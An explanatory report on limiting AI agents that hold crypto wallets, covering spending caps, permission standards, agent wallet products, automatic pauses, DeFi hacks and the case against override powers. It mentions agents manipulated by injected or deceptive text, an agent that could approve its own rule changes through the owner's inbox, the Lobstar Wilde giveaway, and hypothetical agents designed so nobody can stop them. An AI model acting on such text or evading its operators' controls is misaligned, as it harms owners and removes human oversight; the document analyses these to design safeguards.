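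*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes a way to disable the original key. The proposal is still a draft, and it would not by itself invalidate token permits, which are signed messages that grant a token approval, so someone who had stolen the old key could still sign them. Curvegrid's *A Practical Look at EIP-7702 and Wallet Delegation* (2026) adds that wallets still need better support for revoking a delegation.

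Two other drafts deal with permissions. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application requests permission from a wallet to execute transactions on the user's behalf. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines how a smart account delegates powers to another account or contract. ERC-7715 was still a draft in August 2026, according to Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026*, although some wallets already use it. Its text on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site has no complete list of permission types and allows any type that both the application and the wallet support. A company that changes wallets therefore can't assume that the new one supports its old limits.

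MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of a user who lets an application spend 10 USDC a day on ETH for a month. With all the checks above filled in, such a permission might read:

> From 1 to 30 November 2026, the agent's key may spend up to 10 USDC per calendar day (UTC) from this account. It may spend the money only on ETH, through the swap function of one named exchange contract, and the ETH must arrive in this account. Each purchase must bring in at least 99% of the ETH that the oracle's price implies. The key may approve the exchange to take the exact USDC amount of each purchase. The key may not call any other contract or change these terms. The owner may cancel this permission at any time.

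A hijacked agent could take 300 USDC over the month if only the first sentence applied. Under the whole text, it could lose about 3 USDC to bad prices, plus fees, if the oracle and the exchange contract work properly.

### Prompt, signing service or blockchain

An operator can write "never spend more than $1,000 a day" in an agent's prompt, but nothing makes the model comply. It may misread the instruction, lose it when the conversation grows too long, or follow an attacker's text instead. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* adds that a model may repeat a payment after an unexpected retry, and concludes that spending limits have to be enforced outside the model.

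A custodian's signing service is one place to enforce these limits. The custodian holds the key, checks each request against the customer's policy, and signs or refuses. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes a policy as a single file that can list permitted contracts and functions and cap the amount sent to each address. A signing service can use information that isn't on the blockchain, such as sanctions lists, and can add up spending across several blockchains. But the customer depends on the custodian to stay secure and online. If the service goes down while an agent is trying to add collateral to a loan, a liquidator may act first.

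A smart account enforces its limits on the blockchain, no matter who sends a transaction or what software built it. Anyone can inspect the rules, and they keep working even if the wallet company closes. But an account's program normally can't check what the owner's accounts on other blockchains have spent, so a cap of $1,000 on each of five blockchains allows $5,000 in total. The program can also contain a bug, as one version of the Delay Modifier did.

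MetaMask combines limits in code with human approval in its "Guard Mode" for agents, where transactions outside the user's limits need approval through a second factor. Its "Beast Mode" prompts the user only about transactions that look malicious.

### Three agent wallets

Coinbase, Circle (the company that issues USDC) and Trust Wallet all sell wallets for language-model agents. Their documentation describes quite different protections.

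| | Coinbase | Circle | Trust Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Stays in Coinbase's infrastructure | In shares that the agent never sees | In an encrypted file on the user's machine |
| Caps | Per transaction and per session | Per transaction, day, week and month | Daily, set by the developer |
| Address rules | One version pays only x402 services | Allowlists and blocklists for recipients and contracts | Allowlists for assets and addresses |

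Coinbase has two versions of its agent wallet that are easy to mix up. The more restricted one lets the agent pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for payments between machines. The agent can't send money to arbitrary addresses, and only the user can set the spending caps. With the other, the command-line *Agentic Wallet CLI*, an agent can send USDC and swap tokens, subject to caps and sanctions screening. A cap per session limits the total loss only if the agent can't start new sessions by itself. In Coinbase's toolkit for developers, setting a cap per payment in one asset leaves payments in every other asset uncapped.

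Circle's *Custom policies* is unusually clear about what its limits don't cover. A wallet without custom limits can move 100 USDC a month, which is a sensible default. The limits apply only to USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. A token approval counts toward them in full as soon as the agent requests it. But Circle checks only requests made through its service, so a contract can use an existing approval without any check.

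To change a rule, the user has to enter a code that Circle sends by email. An agent that can read the user's inbox could presumably enter the code itself. To change an address list, the user has to delete the old list before setting the new one, so it would be wise to stop the agent first. Circle's *Agent wallets* advises people who run trading agents to commit only money they are comfortable spending.

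Trust Wallet leaves the keys with the user. Its *Key Management* explains that the agent's software needs a password to sign, which it can take from the command line, an environment variable (a setting that programs on the machine can read) or the operating system's keychain. Trust Wallet calls the keychain the most secure. If the password is in an environment variable, a hijacked agent that can run arbitrary commands could read it, decrypt the key file and sign without Trust Wallet's software. Elsewhere, Trust Wallet promises daily caps and allowlists that the developer defines. Those caps would not limit an agent that had extracted the key, unless something outside the machine also enforced them.

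For an agent that only buys data or computing from x402 services, Coinbase's restricted version looks safest because it gives the agent the least to misuse. Circle's rules suit a company that pays known suppliers in stablecoins. Trust Wallet's design doesn't rely on a custodian, but the user has to secure the computer the agent runs on.

### The most an agent can spend

Code limits have an advantage that human review lacks, which is that the owner can calculate the worst case in advance. Suppose an agent may spend $5,000 per clock hour, and three hours pass between its first bad payment and the moment the revocation takes effect. The obvious answer is $15,000, but the agent could spend $20,000. If the trouble starts at 12:59 and ends at 15:59, the agent can use the allowances for the hours beginning at 12:00, 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00. In general:

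maximum spending = cap per window × windows touched before revocation

A period of length T can touch at most T ÷ W + 1 windows of length W, with T ÷ W rounded up to a whole number.

| Cap | Time until revocation | Windows touched | Maximum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per clock hour | 3 hours | 4 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 per clock hour | 63 hours (a weekend) | 64 | $320,000 |
| $5,000 per calendar day | 63 hours (a weekend) | 4 | $20,000 |
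| $5,000 per calendar day | 2 minutes, around midnight | 2 | $10,000 |
| $100 per calendar day | 6 months, until the key expires | about 184 | about $18,400 |

An hourly cap therefore gives little protection over a weekend unless the account also has a daily or weekly cap. A company can calculate the daily cap from the loss it could bear. If that loss is $20,000 and nobody checks the account for 63 hours, the daily cap should be no more than $5,000.

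How much an agent can spend in a short time also depends on how the limit's window is measured. PolicyLayer, a small vendor of spending controls, resets its hourly limit on the hour and its daily limit at midnight, so an agent can spend its full allowance just before a reset and again just after. Circle prevents this with a rolling window, which counts everything the wallet has spent in the period just before each transaction. Under a rolling cap of $5,000 an hour, an owner who revokes the key just under three hours after the first bad payment loses at most $15,000.

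The calculation applies to one cap. If an operator runs three agents, each with its own key and a separate cap on each of two blockchains, the maximum is six times as high.

### Losses the cap doesn't count

An agent can lose money without exceeding its cap, for instance by making bad trades. If only net spending (money out minus money in) counts toward the cap, an agent that repeatedly swaps USDC for ETH and back, losing the permitted 1% on each swap, will have lost half the money after 35 round trips. Counting every sale in full prevents this, but it restricts an honest trading agent much more.

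Borrowing can cause a loss before any money has left the account. An owner with $150,000 of collateral, a liquidation threshold of 80% and a debt of $60,000 has a health factor of 2. If the agent borrows another $58,000 and leaves it in the account, the health factor drops to about 1.02, and a fall of less than 2% in the collateral's price allows liquidation. If the liquidator then repays half the debt for a 5% bonus, the owner loses $2,950. To prevent this, the account could forbid borrowing or require a minimum health factor after every transaction.

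A standing token approval escapes the cap if the agent granted it before the cap existed, or if the account counts only transfers.

Finally, a spending cap has no effect on a system that changes settings instead of spending. Such a system can cost other people money even when its settings have their own limits, as happened with the Aave risk agent.

### Lobstar Wilde, 22 February 2026

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched Lobstar Wilde, a language-model agent built on OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash gave it a Solana wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL and the goal of becoming a millionaire, and told it to make no mistakes. He also gave it an X account. He wrote that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives and avoid telling it what not to do.

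Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When people on X asked it for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them, and mock them in public. On 22 February, a user named Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him all 52,439,283 of its LOBSTAR tokens.

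In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the error to a crash earlier that day. A tool name longer than 200 characters had made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million of them, because it had never saved that fact to a file. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for Treasure David and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole balance for the purchase and sent all of it.

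Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, reports an X user's simpler theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, roughly what 4 SOL would buy, but misplaced the decimal point and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation fits better because the agent sent its entire balance, which a decimal error would have matched only by coincidence. But Pash is the agent's developer, and some traders wondered whether the whole episode was a publicity stunt.

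Reports of the size of the loss vary. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* valued the tokens at about $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. Each figure is a market price multiplied by 52.4 million tokens. The reports probably used prices from different moments, since the price of a token only days old can change greatly within hours. None of these figures measures what a seller could have got. Treasure David reportedly sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, about 9% of the two higher valuations, because there were too few buyers and his own sales pushed the price down. In the simplest kind of exchange pool, a seller who gets 9% of the quoted value has sold ten times as many tokens as the pool held. The agent would have faced the same shortage of buyers, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what it gave away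 that day.

The publicity then raised the price of LOBSTAR. This increase may be the 32% rise that Marino and Juels attribute to SOL. By the end of the weekend, trading fees and the renewed interest had brought the agent's wallet balance to more than $300,000.

Some common limits would have stopped the transfer, but several would have had no effect.

| Limit | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| An instruction to make no mistakes | None, and the agent had one |
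| A cap that counts only stablecoins | None, because the agent sent LOBSTAR |
| A slippage limit | None, because a gift is not a trade |
| A list of permitted recipients | Would have blocked it, along with every other gift to a stranger |
| A cap of $500 per transfer, across all tokens | Would have blocked it, if the account had a price for LOBSTAR |
| A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR per transfer | Would have blocked it without needing a price |

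At the reported valuations, 100,000 LOBSTAR was worth between about $480 and $860, so the last cap would have allowed the agent's usual gifts. It would also need a limit on the daily total, because an agent that believed it owed Treasure David 52 million tokens might have responded to a failed transfer by sending smaller ones, much as the agent Cobo describes doubled its margin when a trade didn't go through.

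The account would have needed a default rule that blocked transfers of any token for which Pash had not yet set a limit. He could not have set a cap on LOBSTAR when he created the wallet, because the token didn't exist yet. Putting only a little money in the wallet would not have been enough either, because anyone can send tokens to a public address. That is how the agent came to hold far more than the $50,000 Pash had given it.

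## Automatic stops and emergency guardians

Pash couldn't have set a cap on a token that didn't exist yet, and other owners will also fail to foresee every way their agents could lose money. Supporters of automatic stops want circuit breakers, which are software rules that halt activity when a measurement, such as how fast money is leaving a contract, passes a set limit. Many protocols also have a guardian, a person or group with a narrow emergency power, usually to pause a contract.

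The main argument for automatic stops is speed. According to Quantstamp's *What to Do in the First 24 Hours After a Protocol Exploit*, thieves took $285 million from Drift in 12 minutes in April 2026. Algithami warns that a hijacked agent could likewise empty wallets before anyone could intervene.

Restarting is much less urgent than stopping, since an hour's delay only inconveniences users. Reopening before the flaw is fixed can lose everything the stop saved, and a monitor that halted a contract because of unusually high withdrawals can't detect whether anyone has fixed the cause. Supporters of automatic stops therefore usually leave the restart to people.

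Even an automatic stop can be too slow. In a flash loan, a trader borrows and repays within one transaction. Hypernative (2026), a company that sells monitoring and automatic pauses, notes that an attack using a flash loan can be over in a single transaction. No outside monitor can interrupt a transaction while the network is executing it. An automatic stop can still help if the attacker's preparations are visible, if the attack needs several transactions, or if the check is part of the contract and runs during the transaction.

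### How an alert becomes a pause

Hypernative's *How an Automated Pause Prevented a $1.52M Exploit on Parallel* (2026) describes a working example. Parallel issues a stablecoin called USDp, and its automatic pause works roughly as follows:

1. Parallel lists the contracts to watch on five blockchains, including the stablecoin, its savings vault and its bridge.
2. The monitor examines activity around them, including newly deployed contracts, and scores how likely each new contract is to be malicious.
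3. A mild deviation from normal sends an alert to a person. A severe one triggers the pause.
4. The monitor signs and broadcasts a transaction that calls the pause function.
5. The contract checks that the sender has permission to pause it and records that it is paused. The functions covered by the pause then refuse to run.

The fourth step must wait at least until the next block, which can take up to 12 seconds on Ethereum. Having the monitor collect signatures would take far longer, so Parallel gave the permission directly to an address that Hypernative controls.

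In a January 2026 proposal, Hypernative asked Balancer, an exchange protocol, to install a module on its emergency Safe account that would let Hypernative's monitor pause pools without waiting for signers. The module can only pause pools. It responds to attacks and to large errors in the contracts that supply pools with token values, with thresholds set by Balancer's developers.

An attacker spent 57 days buying about 99% of the shares in Parallel's Ethereum vault, then deployed a contract on 7 May 2026 to exploit the vault. Hypernative's software flagged the contract and paused Parallel within seconds, and the attacker got nothing. This account comes from Hypernative, the software's vendor, and doesn't explain why the attacker's first transaction failed before the pause blocked a second one. Parallel had another chance to stop the theft, because its bridge takes about four minutes to deliver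 tokens to another blockchain.

No agent was at fault at Parallel. A faulty agent wouldn't normally deploy a malicious contract that a monitor could score, so the monitor has to measure the agent's own transactions. For a payment agent, it could compare each amount with past payments or count payments per hour. For a risk agent, it could simulate a change of settings and count the additional loans that could be liquidated as a result. A pause doesn't shut down the agent's model, which may keep sending transactions that now fail.

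### Choosing what to stop

Pausing a whole contract is the bluntest option, and many protocols have narrower ones.

| Tool | What it stops | What users can usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a contract | Every function the developers made pausable | Depends on the design; sometimes withdraw |
| Freeze one asset | New deposits and loans of that asset | Repay, withdraw, and use other assets |
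| Cut a borrow cap | New loans of that asset | Everything else |
| Limit withdrawals per period | Withdrawals above the limit | Smaller withdrawals, deposits and repayments |
| Review by a second model | The transaction under review | Everything else |

A borrow cap limits how much of a token all users together may borrow. If users have borrowed $80 million under a cap of $100 million, lowering the cap to $80 million stops further borrowing without affecting existing loans. This suits a guardian who suspects, but isn't sure, that a token's price is wrong. A lower cap doesn't stop a thief from withdrawing deposits, so the guardian needs a pause or a withdrawal limit for that.

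In 2023, developers proposed ERC-7265 as an Ethereum standard for withdrawal limits. A protocol that adopts it sends outgoing tokens through a separate circuit-breaker contract, which tracks the flow of each token. If withdrawals exceed a threshold within a set time, the breaker either rejects them or holds the tokens for a cooling-off period while people investigate. Unlike an outside monitor, the breaker runs inside the transaction, so it can stop a theft that takes only one transaction. Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol argues in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* that attackers could no longer drain a whole contract in seconds and that victims could recover most of the money.

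How much the breaker saves depends on the threshold. A contract that holds $100 million and allows withdrawals of 10% of its balance a day can lose $10 million on the first day, and another $9 million on the second if nobody intervenes. Honest depositors also withdraw more during a crash, so a tight limit keeps them from withdrawing when they most want to. A large depositor could use up the limit on purpose to block everyone else's withdrawals.

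An operator can also have a second language model review each transaction an agent proposes. The nearest evidence comes from programming, where Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. An email that misled the agent might mislead the second model too, so it's safer to give the reviewer only the owner's instructions and the simulated balance changes. The reviewer should be able to block a transaction but not approve one that exceeds the account's limits.

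### Who can stop and who can restart

A protocol is more likely to be paused in time during an emergency if any one guardian can pause it alone. Suppose each of four guardians has a 70% chance of responding within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance of a pause within that time is about 65% if it needs three signatures and over 99% if it needs only one.

A post-mortem from the blockchain Mezo shows how unavailable signers can delay an emergency pause. On 19 February 2026, the manager of an investment vault discovered that someone had drained an exchange where the vault kept money. At 15:10 UTC, the manager requested the three signatures, out of a possible four, needed to pause the vault. One signer's hardware had failed and another was travelling, so the pause took effect only at 19:00. The delay probably caused no losses, because the attack had ended about two weeks earlier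 without anyone noticing. Mezo still concluded that pausing should require a smaller share of signatures than actions that could directly affect users' money.

Giving many people this power means that one stolen key can halt a protocol. A guardian's power should therefore be narrow enough that misuse causes only inconvenience. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documents a careful design for a protocol that stakes users' ETH. Committees trigger the breaker manually, and each can pause only the contracts assigned to it, once per contract. A committee can pause a contract again only if Lido's token holders vote to restore that power. The breaker can't restart anything or move funds, and the committee can't choose how long the pause lasts.

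A pause on Lido currently lasts 21 days, which allows about ten days for two consecutive votes, four for a compulsory delay and seven for analysis. An expiry date prevents a rogue committee from freezing a contract forever, but the contract could resume before anyone has repaired it. Lido had to add a way to extend pauses in its earlier system because governance could take longer than the pause.

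Committees also have to send a test transaction at least once a year or lose their power. This removes committees that have disappeared, but a committee whose members lost their keys the day after a test would keep its place for almost a year, and the loss might go unnoticed until an emergency. A monthly drill would be more useful.

Balancer's permissions separate pausing from unpausing. *Payload PR*, a 2024 governance proposal, lets the emergency group pause a new type of pool, but the permissions it lists don't include unpausing. It also warns that someone could coerce those in charge into pausing the pools and then revoking everyone's right to restart them. Some people consider such risks a reason to reject the power to pause altogether.

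### Response times in real attacks

The incidents with the best published timelines are attacks, and none of them was an agent's mistake.

| Attack | Time to pause | Who triggered the pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus, September 2025 | About 20 minutes after the theft | The Venus team | Positions worth $11.4 million returned |
| Balancer, November 2025 | About 20 minutes after the first alert, newer pools only | Automatic system | More than $100 million lost |
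| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | 46 minutes after the theft | Emergency signers | $292 million lost, about $100 million protected |
| Parallel, May 2026 | Seconds after the attacker's contract appeared | Automatic system | Nothing lost |

Venus is a lending protocol. On 2 September 2025, an attacker who controlled a large user's computer tricked him into granting permission to manage his account, and took about $13 million at 09:05:36 UTC. Hypernative (2025) says it contacted Venus within two minutes, although Venus wasn't a customer. Hypernative had flagged the attacker's contract as suspicious more than 17 hours earlier, but without a known victim, nobody could tell what to pause.

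Venus Protocol paused about 20 minutes after the theft, which would normally have been too late. The pause worked because the attacker had left the stolen assets in Venus as collateral for a loan. If the attacker had moved them out in the same transaction, pausing Venus would not have saved them. *Phished Founder, Liquidated Thief*, published by Rekt, a site that runs anonymous accounts of crypto thefts, says Venus stopped borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations, held an emergency vote and reopened at 21:58. The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* (2025) reports that the victim got back positions worth $11.4 million.

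On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in a type of Balancer pool used on several blockchains. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the first alert came at 07:46 UTC, automatic controls had triggered within 20 minutes, and the newer, sixth-version pools were frozen a minute later. Nobody could pause the fifth-version pools, where a pause was most needed. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes a security firm's estimate of about $128 million in losses. Rekt could trace about $111 million to the main attacker and attributes part of the difference to copycats, who appeared within 53 minutes.

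Balancer's developers deliberately made the old pools impossible to pause after a set period. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* says that the original contracts could be paused only in their first three months, after which not even Balancer's own governance could pause them. Later pools had a six-month window. After an earlier hack, *Payload PR* extended the window to four years, arguing that a working pause could have prevented all the losses. But the change applied only to new pools, and money remained in the old ones. An organisation that relies on a pause should therefore keep a list of the dates when its power to pause expires.

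Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ETH. On 18 April 2026, an attacker used a forged message to make Kelp's bridge release 116,500 rsETH at 17:35 UTC, in a single transaction according to Galaxy. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp's emergency signers paused its contracts at 18:21. The attacker tried to take another 40,000 rsETH at 18:26 and again at 18:28, but both attempts failed. OpenZeppelin notes that by then 89,567 of the stolen tokens were on deposit at the lending protocol Aave, which had to freeze its rsETH markets.

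No monitor could have interrupted the first theft, but a withdrawal limit might have reduced it. The bridge must have held at least 156,500 rsETH for the attacker to attempt both withdrawals. A daily limit of 10% of that amount would have capped the first day's loss at about 15,700 rsETH, or $39 million, if it had covered the bridge and worked as intended.

These cases give mixed support to the claim that only machines can respond fast enough. Software responded within seconds only at Parallel. Balancer's automatic controls took up to 20 minutes, about as long as the people at Venus. Missing permissions and unavailable signers also caused delays that faster detection wouldn't have prevented.

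That lesson applies to agent errors too, since guardians need the same permissions and signers no matter who or what caused the loss. Kelp's late pause is also encouraging, because a faulty agent may well repeat its mistake, and a pause after the first loss prevents the rest. However, security companies look for signs of an attack, and a treasury agent that pays the wrong supplier may show none.

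### Most alarms are false

Bad transactions are rare, so even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 transactions are bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. Then

real alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

The detector misses almost nothing, but only about 10 of its roughly 510 alarms, or about 2%, are real. If the 100,000 transactions are one day's traffic, an alarm comes every three minutes on average, and a protocol that paused for ten minutes each time would be closed for most of the day.

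A pause on a single alarm is worth it when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss the pause would prevent, and C the cost of a false pause. With p at 1.9%, L has to be about 50 times C. If a false pause costs $20,000 in lost business and harm to users, the pause makes sense only if it would prevent a loss of more than about $1 million.

The head of the company that runs services for Parallel told Hypernative that he would rather investigate a false pause than miss a real attack by 60 seconds. This is sensible for Parallel's Ethereum vault, which had gone 40 days without an interaction, so a false pause would have done almost no harm. A false pause could do much more harm in a large lending market during a price crash.

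Better detection changes the numbers a great deal.

| Rule for pausing | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 0.5% of good transactions flagged | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| One detector, 0.01% flagged | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors, each at 0.5%, must agree | 9.8 | 2.5 | 80% |

If the detectors make unrelated mistakes, requiring them to agree removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only about one more bad transaction in 100. But two detectors that treat a sharp price fall as an attack will both raise false alarms in a crash. A company should test the detectors on past data that includes the worst days, and count how often both would have triggered.

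Another remedy is to use two thresholds, as Parallel does, so that a weak alarm goes to a person and only a strong one pauses the protocol. Someone must still review the weak alarms, and at two minutes each, 510 of them take 17 hours. People who review alarms that are false 98% of the time will probably tire, as Anthropic's testers did. For weak alarms on an agent's payments, it may be better to hold only the suspicious transaction and let the rest through.

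What a circuit breaker measures matters as much as its threshold. A breaker that triggers on large withdrawals won't respond if a risk agent enters a wrong price limit and exposes healthy loans to liquidation. After Aave's erroneous liquidations, people disagreed about whether the price cap should have had its own breaker.

### Borrowers who can't repay

A pause protects depositors but can expose borrowers to liquidation. If the contract blocks repayments and deposits, a borrower can do nothing while the market price of her collateral falls. When the protocol reopens, liquidation programs can act in the first block, before she knows she can repay.

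The earlier borrower has a token worth $150, a debt of $100 and a liquidation threshold of 80%, so her health factor is 1.2. If the token falls to $120 during the pause, her health factor drops to 0.96. She could have brought it back to 1 by repaying $4, or to 1.2 by repaying $20. Instead, a liquidator repays $50 of her debt and takes $52.50 worth of her collateral, so she loses $2.50 and half her position because she couldn't send a small payment in time.

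Stopping liquidations along with everything else, as Venus did, only postpones the problem until the protocol restarts. Protocols usually address this with a grace period of a set length after reopening, during which the contract accepts repayments and extra collateral but blocks liquidations. According to Rekt, Venus's recovery plan followed the same principle, beginning with a partial restoration so that users could save their positions from liquidation.

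A grace period shifts some risk to the lenders, who depend on liquidations to be repaid. In the example, once the token falls below $105, a 12.5% drop from $120, the collateral no longer covers the debt plus the liquidator's 5%, so the lenders may bear some of the loss. At a crash-level volatility of 200%, the earlier formula for the cost of waiting gives a typical price move of 4.3% over four hours and 10.5% over a day. A four-hour grace period is fairly safe for these lenders, while a day is risky. But real crashes produce extreme moves more often than the formula implies, and the collateral may already have lost more value during the pause.

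The best protection for borrowers is to keep repayments and collateral deposits open during the pause, provided the flaw isn't in those functions. If it is, or if the issuer of the collateral token has blocked all transfers of it, the protocol needs a grace period that starts only when borrowers can act again. It also has to announce the reopening time in advance, because a borrower who is asleep could miss most of a four-hour grace period that begins at 3 a.m. Some borrowers keep the money they would use to repay in the same paused protocol, so the restart has to allow withdrawals before liquidations resume.

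## The case against override powers

Opponents of override powers worry less about honest mistakes, such as most pauses that trap borrowers, than about what the holders of those powers could do deliberately or what a thief or a court could force them to do. They would rather accept some losses that nobody can stop than let anyone interfere with other people's transactions.

This view is much older than AI agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the cypherpunk tradition, which tries to avoid reliance on trusted intermediaries and also gave rise to end-to-end encrypted messaging. Cryptocurrency users sum it up as "not your keys, not your coins", meaning only the holder of a private key should be able to move the money it controls.

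### Keys, discretion and consent

An emergency key is worth stealing, and a thief can also trick or threaten the people who hold it. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, describes how thieves robbed Drift without exploiting a flaw in its contract code. They posed as a trading firm, met Drift contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. Once they had the Security Council's signatures, they listed a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price and removed the withdrawal limits. If Drift had had no administrators, the attackers would have had nobody to deceive. The example is a weaker argument against guardians who can only pause a protocol, since a thief with that power can halt it but not empty it.

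Override also gives a few people discretion over everyone else's property. Whoever can stop a rogue agent's trade can also stop a competitor's, or one that a government dislikes. Even people who use the power honestly can make mistakes. Travers Smith raises the possibility that investigators will mistakenly trace stolen money to an innocent person's address. If a council can seize the money at that address, the person loses it before they can dispute the seizure.

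Opponents add that users chose a system in which nobody could reverse a transaction. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ETH, a third of its capital. Many participants accepted a change to the ledger that moved the money back without the thief's key. Others refused, on the principle that "code is law", and kept using the unaltered ledger as Ethereum Classic. Travers Smith points out that Ethereum Classic has never had the same following, which suggests that most users will choose a rescue over the principle if the loss is large enough. Still, the dissenters had a ledger without the change to use, an alternative that users of a paused contract don't have.

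These objections are stronger when the override affects other people's money. A company that stops its own payment agent affects only its own account, so nobody else has grounds to complain. The guardian of a lending protocol can trap strangers' deposits, and the administrators of a whole network can affect people who have never used the protocol where the incident occurred.

### When the power brings a duty

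If someone is able to move stolen money, a court may order them to do it. In February 2022, a thief took $320 million from Wormhole, a blockchain bridge, and some of the assets ended up in vaults at Oasis, a lending application. According to Travers Smith, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained an English High Court order that told Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to exploit a known vulnerability in its own code and take the assets back. The court could require Oazo to use this ability even though the company had apparently never meant to have it.

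Opponents conclude that developers can safely refuse to seize money only if they have no power to seize it. Even then, they may face claims. In *Tulip Trading*, a company argued that Bitcoin's developers, who have no emergency key, owed duties to owners who had lost access to their coins, because the developers controlled the software. The Court of Appeal decided in 2023 only that the argument was serious enough to go to trial, and it treated the degree of control as the central issue. By the same reasoning, a firm that could have stopped a customer's agent and didn't might face a claim for the loss, though no court in these cases has ruled on that.

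### Agents that their operators can't stop

Some developers want to remove the operator's control over the agent itself. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and the Oasis blockchain network (no relation to the Oasis above) that lets developers run agents inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed parts of a processor that protect a program from the owner of the machine. The design is meant to work like this:

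1. The developer publishes the agent's code and loads it into the sealed hardware.
2. The program creates its private key there, so no person ever sees it.
3. The hardware issues a certificate of which code is running, and anyone can compare that with the published version.
4. If the developer has left no way to update the code, nobody can edit the agent or sign in its place.

An operator who can edit a trading agent can also tell it to send him customers' deposits. If the agent is sealed so that he can't edit it, customers can inspect its code and don't have to trust him.

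Sealed hardware still requires trust in other people. Its certificate is only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from sealed hardware. Allen and colleagues distinguish integrity (the program ran as written), confidentiality (outsiders can't read its secrets) and availability (it keeps running). Sealed hardware can provide the first two, but the machine's owner can still unplug it, so an agent needs copies on machines with different owners to keep running. Someone has to pay for those machines, unless the agent earns enough to pay for them itself. If the agent calls a language model over the internet, the company that runs the model can cut it off. The hardware can prove which website a price came from, but not that the price is correct.

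Sealing an agent does not protect against its own mistakes. A language model that follows instructions hidden in a supplier's email is still running as written, and the certificate will confirm this. Lobstar Wilde would still have given away its tokens on sealed hardware, and Pash could not have stopped it from giving away anything else.

Most agents with wallets are far less independent than this. Their operators can still stop the program, rewrite the prompt, cancel the model subscription and usually copy the key. Allen and colleagues note that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", and a supposedly autonomous agent running on its developer's server fits that description.

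Marino and Juels, on the other hand, think that a truly unstoppable agent would be dangerous. If nobody knows who launched it and its copies run on many machines, the authorities have nobody to give an order to. Any harmful contract the agent has deployed can keep attracting victims after the agent is gone. The agent could also recruit people who would never have trusted it to pay, by putting a bounty in a contract that pays automatically once someone completes a task. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Marino and Juels concede that the harms would be milder where blockchains are less irreversible than supposed.

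The paper proposes research into kill switches for contracts and into wallets that need a human signature. It would limit these controls to agents, because the blockchain community would otherwise reject them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that agents' transactions may look just like people's, since a network can't apply a special rule to agents it can't recognise. A developer can build a kill switch into their own agent to protect against errors, but someone who wants an unstoppable agent will leave it out.

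The people who run the network may be the only ones still able to override an agent like that. Those who run Sui and Arbitrum have used such a power, in each case to stop a thief and not to correct an agent's error.

### Sui and Arbitrum

| | Sui, May 2025 | Arbitrum, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | About $223 million from the exchange Cetus | About $292 million from Kelp DAO |
| Who froze the money | Validators with more than a third of the stake | At least nine of 12 Security Council members |
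| Authority | Each validator's ability to refuse transactions | Emergency power to replace core contracts |
| Time after the theft | A few hours | About 58 hours |
| Amount frozen | About $162 million (73%) | 30,766 ETH, about $71 million (24%) |
| Who decided on release | Validators and other stakeholders | Token holders, subject to a court |

Cetus was the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus's code and moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators then began to ignore transactions from the attacker's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who hold more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over one third can block it.

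Refusing transactions froze the stolen money, but to return it the validators had to install a protocol change that let a designated address move it without the attacker's signature. The vote on the change ended a week after the theft, with 90.9% of the stake in favour and the Sui Foundation abstaining.

Justin Bons of the investment firm Cyber Capital accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions, and said a network with only 114 validators was centralised. The objection is that other people's votes should never decide whether someone can use their own money. Supporters could answer that the vote was public and the majority overwhelming, but a large majority doesn't meet that objection.

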